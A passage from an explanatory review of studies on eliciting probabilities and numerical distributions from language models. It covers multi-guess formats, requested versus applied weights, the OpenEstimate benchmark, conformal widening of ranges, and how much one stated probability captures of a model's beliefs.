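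In the main stage, Jhang tested for biases known from human judgment, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Of 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. At least six of those 11 compared one kind of direct question with another, so they don't show whether the five estimates helped. Of the rest, some effects were helpful and others harmful. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful.

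In that test, the model learned that something had happened and then had to say how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. The five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points. No estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five puts their average below the right answer. But the format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points, so the 100% limit can't fully explain the format's effect.

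Asking for five estimates had equally uneven effects on how much irrelevant numbers influenced the models' answers. Jhang measured this influence on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to the number. The influence fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

### Requesting weights and applying them

A later stage separated the effect of requesting weights from the effect of applying them, which researchers can easily confuse. Requesting weights changes the prompt and may lead the model to write different guesses, while applying them changes only the analyst's arithmetic on guesses already written.

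In an invented example, the right answer is 40%. When asked for five guesses without weights, a model writes 38, 40, 40, 42 and 45, which average 41. When asked for guesses with weights, it writes 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average is 44 and the plain average is 46. Asking for weights therefore increased the error from 1 point to 4, even when the weights were used. An analyst who collected only the second set would conclude that weights help, because 44 is closer to 40 than 46 is.

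Jhang ran this comparison on four models, using problems whose answers can be calculated. In some, the model had to update a probability using evidence. In others, it had to combine the success rates of two groups, stated either as successes or as failures. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Measure | One estimate | Arithmetic step by step | Several guesses, no weights | Several guesses with weights |
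|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in updating a probability | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error in combining success rates | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between the success and failure versions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Applying the weights to guesses already written lowered the measures by 0.05 to 0.07 points, a change about 42 to 58 times smaller.

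Several guesses were more accurate than a single estimate for combining success rates. When the guesses were weighted, that gain depended on one model, Gemma 4 26B, without which they would have been 2.8 points worse than single estimates. Asking the model to do the arithmetic step by step worked best on every measure, as expected for problems that arithmetic can solve. Forecasts of real events can't be solved by arithmetic alone, so these results may not apply to them.

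Other changes to the format did not clearly help either. In an exploratory round, giving a single estimate first and then listing the five guesses in ascending order seemed to help some models. When Jhang tested both changes on new problems with a plan fixed in advance, neither had a detectable effect across the four models. Asking for answers on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100 increased errors by 7 to 12 points.

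Jhang found one modest gain, in probabilities over possible answers. The models judged three outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true. When the prompt required the probabilities to total 100%, the average error after rescaling was 8.67 points. When the prompt dropped that requirement and the analyst rescaled the answers, the error was 7.40 points. The improvement was barely statistically significant. The models also favored the right outcome more often, 82% of the time instead of 78%, but that increase could be due to chance.

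Asking about each outcome in a separate conversation gave an error of 8.44. Rescaling those answers to total 100% cut the error by nearly a fifth, to 6.96, which was not significantly better than 7.40. Together with the results from Wang, Ma and Liu, this suggests that the probabilities should total 100%, but that the analyst can usually rescale them afterwards. The models were unreliable at making them total 100%, averaging 102.6% even when the prompt required it.

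### Numerical quantities

The main test of numerical distributions is *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 178 statistics on health, company finance and the job market. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain blood mercury level. The researchers computed each statistic from a public or commercial database, and chose the conditions at random so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The model gave each distribution by choosing one of three standard curves and setting its center and spread.

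One study compared the mean of each model's distribution with an estimate from a few random records in the same database. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records in 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job-market questions. Against an estimate from 30 records, it was closer in 38%, 51% and 9%. Across all the models, a distribution was roughly as accurate as an estimate from five records, which is useful when data are scarce. In most cases, combining o4-mini's distribution with the records gave a better estimate than the records alone.

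Renda and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the distribution:

- the parameters of the curve
- the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles
- the mean and standard deviation

The choice of format made no meaningful difference to accuracy or calibration for either model tested, o4-mini or GPT-4o. All three formats produce a full distribution, so this comparison can't show whether asking for one improves on asking for a single number. It also leaves out bins, the format that most human studies used.

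The wording of the prompts may also have made the comparison less clear. The prompt for the mean described it as "your estimate of the most likely value", which is the mode. The prompt for parameters needed a long explanation that one curve uses logarithms. If the model enters 30 when it means $30, the curve's median becomes about $10 trillion. Percentiles avoid this mistake, which is a practical reason to prefer them even if they are no more accurate.

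*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested only direct ranges. It asked eleven models for a value and a 95% range on up to 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Using a stronger model helped, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 10%, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

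In OpenEstimate, the best models had over 80% of the true values within two standard deviations of the mean on the health and job-market questions. For a bell curve, that band is also a 95% range. But the two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so the contrast with the previous result is only a reason to run a proper test.

Hobor and colleagues then corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the model's miss by the width of its range. They chose a number q large enough to cover about 95% of these ratios, and replaced every remaining range with

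Value ± q × stated width

If q is 3, for example, a range of 28% to 32% around an estimate of 30% becomes 18% to 42%. In most cases, the corrected ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The same method could also widen the ranges people give.

No 2026 experiment appears to have compared direct and derived numerical estimates from the same model. Such a test would need to ask separate copies of the model for a mean, a range and a full distribution, and to include stretched ranges in the comparison. Moore does not appear to have published results from his planned comparison of people and language models.

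### How much does one stated probability leave out?

For yes-or-no events, asking a model for a distribution may draw out little new information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. The cases were split evenly among patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Some questions called for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

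The researchers assumed that a single degree of belief lay behind all 16 answers to a case, and used some of the answers to predict the others. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs of cases that they ranked correctly, where 50% is what guessing would achieve. To see how much one stated probability contributes, they computed

Share captured = (score using the stated probability − 50%) / (score using all the other answers − 50%)

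For example, scores of 92% and 95% would give a share of 42/45, or 93%. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

These predictions concern what the model will say or do next, not what happens in the world, so a model that is consistently wrong would score just as well. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the severe overconfidence in the question-and-answer tests. The task may also explain part of the difference, because in those tests the model rated an answer it had just argued for, while Smolin and Wilder chose the events for the model. People, too, are better at judging a range someone else chose than at producing their own.

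They also had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. If that holds more widely, averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning would leave about 60% of the variance, even if the answers were otherwise independent, while averaging five from separate conversations would leave 20%. An analyst who wants a steadier probability for a yes-or-no event should therefore ask the plain question in several separate conversations rather than ask for five guesses in one reply.
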